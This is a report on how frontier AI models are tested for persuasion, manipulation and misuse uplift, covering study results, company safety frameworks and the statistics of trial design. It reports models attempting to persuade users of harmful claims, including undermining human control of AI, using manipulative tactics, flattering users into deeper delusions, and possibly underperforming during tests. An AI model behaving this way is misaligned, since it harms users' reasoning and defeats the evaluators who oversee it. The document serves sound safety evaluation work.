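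Every outcome differed between at least two countries in every subject. Most of these differences involved India, which differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves, in principle and with money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

These comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so they show how often people in each country changed their minds or acted, but not whether the model had a larger effect in one country than in another. Indian participants might have been more willing to sign a petition or donate regardless of the model. Even so, a developer that tested only British volunteers would have little basis for predicting how people in India would behave.

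### Testing whether models will try

Google DeepMind's experiments used fairly harmless topics, because it would be unethical to let a model try to recruit a volunteer into a terrorist group. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind *It's the Thought that Counts*, avoids this problem by replacing the volunteer with another model. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*. Researchers instruct the model being tested to persuade a user of something. A second model plays the user, starting with a particular belief and replying to the arguments. A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the first one tried to persuade.

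The test covers 600 topics, from harmless opinions about cake to serious crimes. It is cheap enough to repeat for each new model, and it exposes no one to the arguments. Kowal and colleagues also argue that experiments with human volunteers can miss persuasion that rarely succeeds. If a model persuaded one person in 10,000 to commit a violent crime, the harm could be serious, but an experiment with a few hundred volunteers would probably detect no effect.

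In August 2025, even a cautious model, Claude Opus 4, attempted persuasion in about 30 per cent of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the rate had fallen to nearly zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on clearly harmful topics, but that both models refused only 15 to 20 per cent of the time on conspiracy theories and undermining human control of AI.

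Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion in almost every case, even on clearly harmful topics, compared with 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A plainer version of the instruction reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 75 per cent. Its rate also fell when it reasoned more before answering, from about 90 per cent at the low setting to about 25 per cent at the high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting. All three companies have since released newer models.

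The near-zero results show that developers can train models to refuse such requests. The test does not show whether a real person would have believed any of the arguments. It also counts every attempt at persuasion, honest or not, so it does not measure manipulation as Google DeepMind defines it. A simulated user may not behave like a person. When Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy conversations with simulated participants, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real ones.

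The two organisations' results for Gemini 3 Pro illustrate the difference between a model's willingness to manipulate and its influence on people. Google DeepMind ran an experiment with 610 British participants for its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The new model used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there was no statistically significant difference in how much the two models influenced people. Kowal and colleagues object that the experiment was too small to detect such a difference. On one measure, the estimated odds of changing sides more than doubled, but with a very wide margin of error.

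They are right that the result doesn't show the models were equally influential. But they also call greater influence the most likely explanation, and such an imprecise estimate only weakly supports that. The later study of 10,101 people doesn't resolve the question, because it did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Willingness to manipulate also depends heavily on the task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings, including negotiations and work as agents. For each setting, they ranked the models by how often each one manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean that the order was always the same and 0 would mean that one ranking gave no information about another.

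The causes also differed: the models' instructions and incentives mattered most when they had a reason to misrepresent what they would do in future, while the difficulty of the task mattered most when they had a reason to misrepresent a fact. Six models are too few to estimate correlations precisely, but the result is a reason to distrust any single ranking of models by how manipulative they are.

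*CogManip* (2026) ranks 13 models using 1,000 scenarios and 15 manipulative strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models scored significantly higher than the other nine. Models with greater general ability tended to manipulate more, but GPT-5.4 was an exception, which suggests that training can make a model more capable without making it more manipulative. Zaman and colleagues' evidence suggests that the order might be quite different on another set of tasks.

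### Harm that no one intends

A definition of manipulation that requires a deliberate attempt to bypass someone's reasoning excludes cases where a chatbot reinforces a delusion or encourages self-harm without anyone intending it. The person's reasoning may suffer just as much in these cases. They can occur because developers train models to give answers that people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. For example, someone who believes that strangers are following them may find the chatbot sympathetic and return every day, becoming more certain each time, even if no single reply contains a lie or a threat.

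The persuasion tests are poorly suited to detecting this. Google DeepMind scored movement towards a goal that researchers gave the model, but here the model has no such goal. FAR.AI's judge checks for attempts to persuade, so it might miss a model that merely agrees. A test called DarkBench does check for flattery and for tactics that keep users talking, but according to Akbulut and colleagues it examines single replies, so it can't show whether a belief grows stronger over weeks. They also list mental health, companionship and romance as settings their own study left out.

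Google DeepMind has some evidence that manipulative tactics can appear without a hidden goal. In one part of its Gemini 3 Pro tests, the company told the model only to help a simulated user reach a decision. The model still used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did under the same instruction. Evaluators therefore need to test ordinary requests for help as well as instructions to persuade, although this result doesn't show that such tactics harm vulnerable people.

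A better test would follow people, or realistic simulations of them, through many conversations and record whether the model questioned a false belief or suggested getting help. Experimenters could not ethically encourage a delusion in a volunteer, so for the most serious harms they would have to rely on simulations and records of real use. The records involve real people but have no control group, which makes it hard to tell whether using a chatbot made someone's distress worse or they used it more because they were already getting worse.

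### A capability threshold or monitoring after release

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe their approach to manipulation as exploratory, but their policies differ. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if the change could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale.

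The company sets an alert level meant to give warning before a model reaches the threshold. Before releasing a model that has reached the threshold, the company must add safeguards and document a case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The advantage is that a dangerous result can delay a release before anyone has misused the model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the highest odds ratio for a change in belief in its tests was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert level. If 20 per cent of people had changed their beliefs without AI, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 47 per cent did so after talking to the model. The model card doesn't give the alert level, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it.

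Google DeepMind bases its decision mainly on influence, so Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold despite its greater use of manipulative tactics. That is reasonable for a rule about severe outcomes, because tactics predict influence poorly. But process harm could increase from one model to the next without triggering the rule.

OpenAI took persuasion out of its main system of capability thresholds in April 2025. It relies instead on written rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations to find and disrupt influence operations, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than through tests before release. This policy may change, because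 OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The influence operations and frauds that Anthropic uncovered depended on accounts, audiences and automated delivery. A laboratory conversation would not have revealed these, which supports OpenAI's argument.

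But monitoring has a serious weakness because it starts only after people have access to the model. If a developer plans to publish a model's files, testing beforehand is the developer's last chance to decide that the model is too manipulative to release.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI agree more than their policies suggest. Google DeepMind says that harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so it recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of a model capable of manipulation. OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed to meet, but a slow harm that society can counter would fit poorly with the criterion about immediate or irremediable harm.

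A developer can also use both experiments and monitoring. Google DeepMind uses what it learns from monitoring after release to update its risk assessments, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes assessments of harmful manipulation, weapons and cyberattacks. An experiment can show that a model is unusually persuasive before anyone misuses it, while monitoring can find a campaign that reaches a very large number of people with a model that is only moderately persuasive.

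## How to design and interpret a text-only evaluation

A capability threshold is useful only if a developer can tell whether a model has reached it. The most detailed official advice on how to find out is in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from a body within NIST, the American standards agency. It covers deliberate misuse of general-purpose models, including those with tools. Official advice is still developing, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a newer draft. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the American government's current name for AI.)

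### From a feared outcome to a task

An evaluator starts by naming a specific harmful outcome, because no test can show whether a model is dangerous in general. Suppose the outcome is that a company pays a forged invoice. The evaluator then chooses an actor, say a fraudster who knows the company's suppliers but writes poor English. Writing a convincing letter is the obstacle that the model might remove. A test with fluent writers would miss the danger, because they don't face that obstacle.

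The American institute calls such a description a threat profile. The profile should also set out the chain of tasks that leads to the harm and identify which tasks a model could help with. CSIS recommends recording what human work and physical constraints would remain, and whether the same ability could help defenders. For example, a model that writes convincing forgeries might also be good at spotting them.

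The institute lists motivational obstacles, such as the belief that a project is too difficult, alongside a lack of knowledge, money or equipment. Text could weaken the motivational obstacles by making a complicated project look manageable, even without teaching anyone a skill. A test that records only whether people succeed would miss this effect, so the institute suggests also measuring their speed, confidence and motivation.

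The choice of actor determines who should take part. The institute recommends testing participants' skills at the start instead of relying on their own descriptions, and giving them as much time as a real attacker would have. If evaluators must fit weeks of work into a few hours, they should shrink the task to match. To test whether a model helps people plan, evaluators can set a goal and let participants find a method. To test whether it helps people troubleshoot, they can hand out a procedure with deliberate mistakes.

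### Three baselines, different verdicts

The amount of uplift depends on the baseline as well as the model. OpenAI compares its models with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Google DeepMind uses a similar baseline, a world without generative AI. The American institute instead asks evaluators to account for whatever people can already use, including existing models.

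Suppose 25 per cent of novices complete a harmless laboratory task with help from a new model, and its developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that at least triples their success rate. The figures below are invented.

| Baseline | Success rate at baseline | Ratio with the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5% | 5.0 | Add safeguards |
| Today's internet, without chatbots | 10% | 2.5 | No action |
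| Another available model | 24% | 1.04 | No action |

The new model is equally capable in all three comparisons, but it looks dangerous compared with the tools of 2021 and almost irrelevant compared with its closest rival.

The main advantage of a fixed baseline is that it can't rise as models improve. If ten successive models each added 2 percentage points, the success rate would rise from 5 to 25 per cent. Evaluators who compared each model only with the one before would find a ratio of at most 1.4, for the rise from 5 to 7 per cent. None of the models would trigger the rule, even though the success rate had risen fivefold.

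A 2021 baseline is hard to reproduce because websites and search engines have changed and people know more than they did then. Researchers usually give the comparison group today's internet and block AI tools, which may make the baseline somewhat higher than in 2021. A large gain over a 2021 baseline also doesn't show that withholding a model would protect anyone, because an attacker can use a free, downloadable model instead if one is nearly as helpful.

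Comparison with other models is therefore more relevant to a decision about release. Google DeepMind first judges whether a model has reached a threshold, and then considers, among other things, whether a rival's public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards. If one does, the company regards its own release as less likely to increase the risk materially.

If companies argue that a model adds little risk because a rival's model is just as capable, two companies could each point to the other's model and neither improve its safeguards. The argument is more convincing when the rival model is downloadable, because nobody can recall the copies, whereas a company can add safeguards to an online model at any time. Evaluators can avoid much of the confusion between capability and added risk by reporting two results, one against a fixed baseline to show what the model can do and one against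 current models to show what its release would add.

### What access to give the model

To measure a text-only capability, evaluators have to switch off the model's browser, code execution and other tools. They should then run the same tasks with the tools on. If a model scores 40 per cent without tools and 65 per cent with them, the tools add 25 points, and removing them would still leave 40. Evaluators need both tests because testing only with tools on would not show how much the model can do without them, and testing only with tools off would understate what the finished product can do.

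Access to tools can make a substantial difference to a model's performance. The U.S. AI Safety Institute reports that in pilot studies with its British counterpart, models did better on tasks involving DNA and protein sequences when they could run code and use specialised software. In a trial that compares people with and without the model, evaluators also need to give both groups the same search engines and ordinary software. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of better software for the effect of the model.

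Evaluators must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on, because a refusal can look like a lack of knowledge. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. It scores 30 per cent overall and 75 per cent on the questions it attempted, but neither figure measures its knowledge of the whole set. If a version without refusal training answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right, 70 per cent is a much better estimate of what the model knows.

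The American institute suggests testing a model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside the finished product. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators may need a version without safety training even when the public gets only monitored access, because safeguards can fail and anyone who obtains the model's files may be able to remove the safeguards. An outside evaluator who has only the public version can still measure how much help it gives, but can't treat its refusals as evidence that it lacks the ability.

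The two results measure different things, so a developer shouldn't merge them into one score. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to automated tests, classifies refusal testing as a safeguard check and excludes it for that reason.

Even with the safeguards off, a measured score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do. Evaluators have limited time, while users may spend months after a model's release finding better ways to work with it. Models may also underperform when tested. OpenAI therefore treats the result of one round of testing as a minimum. The American institute advises evaluators to compare their effort and resources with an attacker's, and suggests leaving a margin of safety that grows with the severity and uncertainty of the risk.

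A model's score may be higher than its real ability if the test questions were in its training data. Even when a score is a true lower bound on ability, it is not a lower bound on harm. The institute warns that cheap tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm.

### Setting the trigger in advance

Before they see any results, evaluators should decide which result would lead to action, because an inconvenient result is easy to dismiss afterwards. They also need to act before a model becomes dangerous, since the next version may arrive before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below each of its critical capability levels.

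Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it scores 80 per cent on some test. It tests every six months, and scores have been rising by up to 10 points between tests. If the alert threshold were also 80, a model that scored 75 would pass, and its successor might reach 85 before anyone tested it. An alert threshold of 70 would give enough warning. If progress doubled to 20 points every six months, the company would have to lower the threshold to 60 or test every three months. Google DeepMind allows for either response when progress speeds up.

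When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to change the alert threshold. Changing it is reasonable when a test proves too easy, but a company that moved the threshold whenever a model reached it would have no real commitment. Publishing each change, with the reasons, would help outsiders judge whether it was justified.

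An alert threshold also relies on fairly steady progress. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can reliably predict the gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous capability, or be sure there will be a gap. More frequent testing reduces this problem but can't remove it, because a single new model might pass the alert threshold and also reach the dangerous capability.

### How many people a trial needs

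Suppose evaluators want to detect a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent. They choose a two-sided 5 per cent test, which looks for a change in either direction and would give a false alarm one time in 20 if the model had no effect. They also want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

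(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The middle part measures the chance variation in the two groups' results. The formula divides by the square of the difference that the evaluators want to detect, so small differences require very large trials.

The trial would need about 860 people in total. A trial with 75 people in each group, about the size of Active Site's laboratory trial, would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the same doubling.

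Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95 per cent power, because they think overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. That would increase the required sample to about 715 people per group. They also suggest planning for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. Detecting a rise from 5 to 25 per cent would take fewer than 80 people per group, even with 95 per cent power.

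The cost of a trial therefore depends far more on the size of the effect it is designed to detect than on the choice between 80 and 95 per cent power. But a trial designed to detect a fivefold increase in success rate would probably miss a doubling, which could matter a great deal if thousands of people might attempt something harmful.

A null result from a small trial means only that the trial didn't detect an effect. If 4 of 75 people succeed in each group, the estimated difference is zero, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 percentage points worse with the model to 7 points better. The model could still more than double the success rate. If 22 of 430 people succeed in each group, the interval runs from about 3 points worse to 3 points better, which is good evidence against a doubling.

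Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for such results. Evaluators state in advance the largest increase they would accept, and call the model safe on this measure only if the data rule out a larger one. With a limit of 5 points, the trial with 430 people per group would pass and the one with 75 would not, although both measured a difference of zero.

Published trials have often been too small for this. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine tests of models on harmful tasks, two of which had only eight or ten people in each group. Results can also vary between tests of the same model. On a task that involved planning to acquire biological weapons, they list an uplift ratio of 2.1 from Anthropic's document for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 1.5 for the same model from a later document. Chance, different participants or a different design could explain the gap, so neither number is a precise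 measure of the uplift the model provides.

Average scores can also hide large gains by a few people. The American institute suggests looking closely at the highest performers, because a model that greatly helps a few capable people could be dangerous even if it does little for everyone else. Evaluators need to plan this analysis in advance, since some people in any group will do unusually well by chance.

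### Ruling a capability out and establishing it

Some tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability but can't show that it has one. For example, a model that fails easy questions about a subject is unlikely to give good advice on a difficult project in that subject, but a model that answers them all may still be unable to give such advice.

OpenAI makes this distinction for the automated tests it runs before release. A poor result is enough to rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but a good result needs further investigation, for example by human experts. The table applies the same reasoning to several kinds of test that the American institute describes.

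| Test | If the model does badly | If the model does well |
|---|---|---|
| A task much easier than the harmful one | Good evidence that it lacks the capability | Little evidence either way |
| One essential step of the harmful task | Good evidence, unless there is a way around that step | This step is less of an obstacle, but others may remain |
| A harmless substitute that requires the same skills | Good evidence, if the trial was large and the model well used | Good evidence that it has the capability |

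Easy tests have become less useful as models have improved. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, leading models often match experts on the simpler chemical and biological tasks, so these tests can no longer rule much out. The developer must then either pay for a more realistic test or assume the model may be dangerous. OpenAI has sometimes made that assumption, treating a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not show that it hadn't.

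Barnett and Thiergart say that ruling out a capability depends on three assumptions. The evaluators must have thought of every important route to harm. A model that fails the test must also be unable to do the real task. And the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability, or at least as much of it as an attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish these assumptions, when that is safe, and let outside experts review the reasons for them. They think developers may be able to justify the assumptions for misuse by people, but see no good way yet to do so for models that act autonomously.

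Barnett and Thiergart would also have regulators halt development if a developer can't adequately justify the assumptions behind its evaluations. OpenAI responds to uncertainty by adding safeguards instead of halting. The stricter rule gives developers a stronger incentive to improve their tests. But Barnett and Thiergart say that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, so the rule might stop almost every developer, including those whose models are harmless.

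A cheaper way to rule out a capability is to compare a new model with an older, well-studied one. In the American institute's example, model A provided uplift in a laboratory trial, and model B scores much lower on written troubleshooting questions. The institute suggests that a developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable, but that conclusion is weak because B could be less helpful than A and still be dangerous. The argument is stronger if A gave no worrying uplift in a large trial, since a clearly weaker model would then probably give none either.

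### Ethics and secrecy

Even when a trial uses a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, the volunteers need to give informed consent and work safely. They also must not gain a dangerous skill from the trial, which is one reason to test separate steps instead of a complete process.

Researchers can't easily tell how well a substitute task predicts the harmful one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing each task with 18 numbers, for qualities such as its complexity and the knowledge it requires, and using them to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. In an example with made-up values, a substitute with a similarity score of 0.78 has an 88 per cent chance of being valid.

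The idea could make the choice of tasks less arbitrary, but the example sets a low standard. A substitute counts as valid if uplift on it has a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the target task, and a correlation of 0.25 would explain only about 6 per cent of the variation. Researchers can also test the method only on safer tasks and hope that the relationship holds for the most dangerous ones, because checking it there would require the experiment that the substitute was meant to avoid.

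Other researchers need published details to check a result, but an attacker might use the same details. The American institute suggests publishing the general method, the broad categories of attacker and how evaluators chose their experts. It advises more caution with detailed attack scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios and newly discovered ways to cause harm. Evaluators should also consider whether details that look harmless separately would be dangerous together.

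Secrecy makes it easier to hide a poor study. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that government institutes keep a secure register, where researchers would file their plans before collecting data and independent experts would review those plans. The register would keep the sensitive parts from the public while preventing researchers from quietly changing their main measure after seeing the results.

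Evaluators can safely report much of what readers need, including how many people took part, how they were recruited, which tools they had and how often the model refused. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine tests, four of which have no reported sample size.

### Keeping up with new models

A result applies only to the model version tested and the conditions at the time. Google DeepMind fully reassesses a later version if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It uses general benchmarks and shorter versions of its safety tests to decide whether this has happened. CSIS wants American government agencies to require recurring tests of the advanced models they buy. An unchanged model may also need reassessment if users have found better ways to use it or an outside barrier, such as the difficulty of buying equipment, has weakened.

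Critics can fairly object that human trials are too slow. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that a large trial may take months, while leading models change from week to week.

One answer is to reserve human trials for the models that most need them. The American institute recommends starting with cheap automated tests and moving to more expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice, similarly describes automated tests as useful when time, expertise or money is short, but not sufficient for every need. This approach saves less than it used to because the strongest models now do well on many of the cheap tests.

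Vaccaro and colleagues also propose using past trials to build a formula that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Developers would run another trial only as an occasional check or when the predicted uplift was worrying. This could work once there are enough trials, but their list contains only nine uplift ratios, from tests with different tasks and scoring. A formula that used several benchmarks could fit those nine ratios closely and still predict the next one badly. Active Site's trial also suggests caution, because models that did very well on written questions gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory.

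The other part of the objection is that trials are artificial. Volunteers have no criminal motive, and they work on substitute tasks with equipment that someone else usually provides. These conditions affect both groups, as they did in Active Site's trial, so the difference between the groups can still be informative. That difference might not be the same for real attackers.

The institute suggests checking test results for widely used models against what people have actually done with them. If a test had implied that an older model would make some crime much easier, but years of use produced no sign of this, evaluators would have some reason to think the test exaggerated the danger. They would first have to consider whether safeguards had prevented the crime or few people had tried it.

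Slow trials can also improve the quick tests. The institute suggests that evaluators who run a laboratory trial every year could design automated tests around the abilities that proved critical in it. SecureBio and RAND did something similar when they gave 2026 models the planning problem that many of Active Site's participants had failed to solve. A developer can repeat such a test for every new model without recruiting participants.
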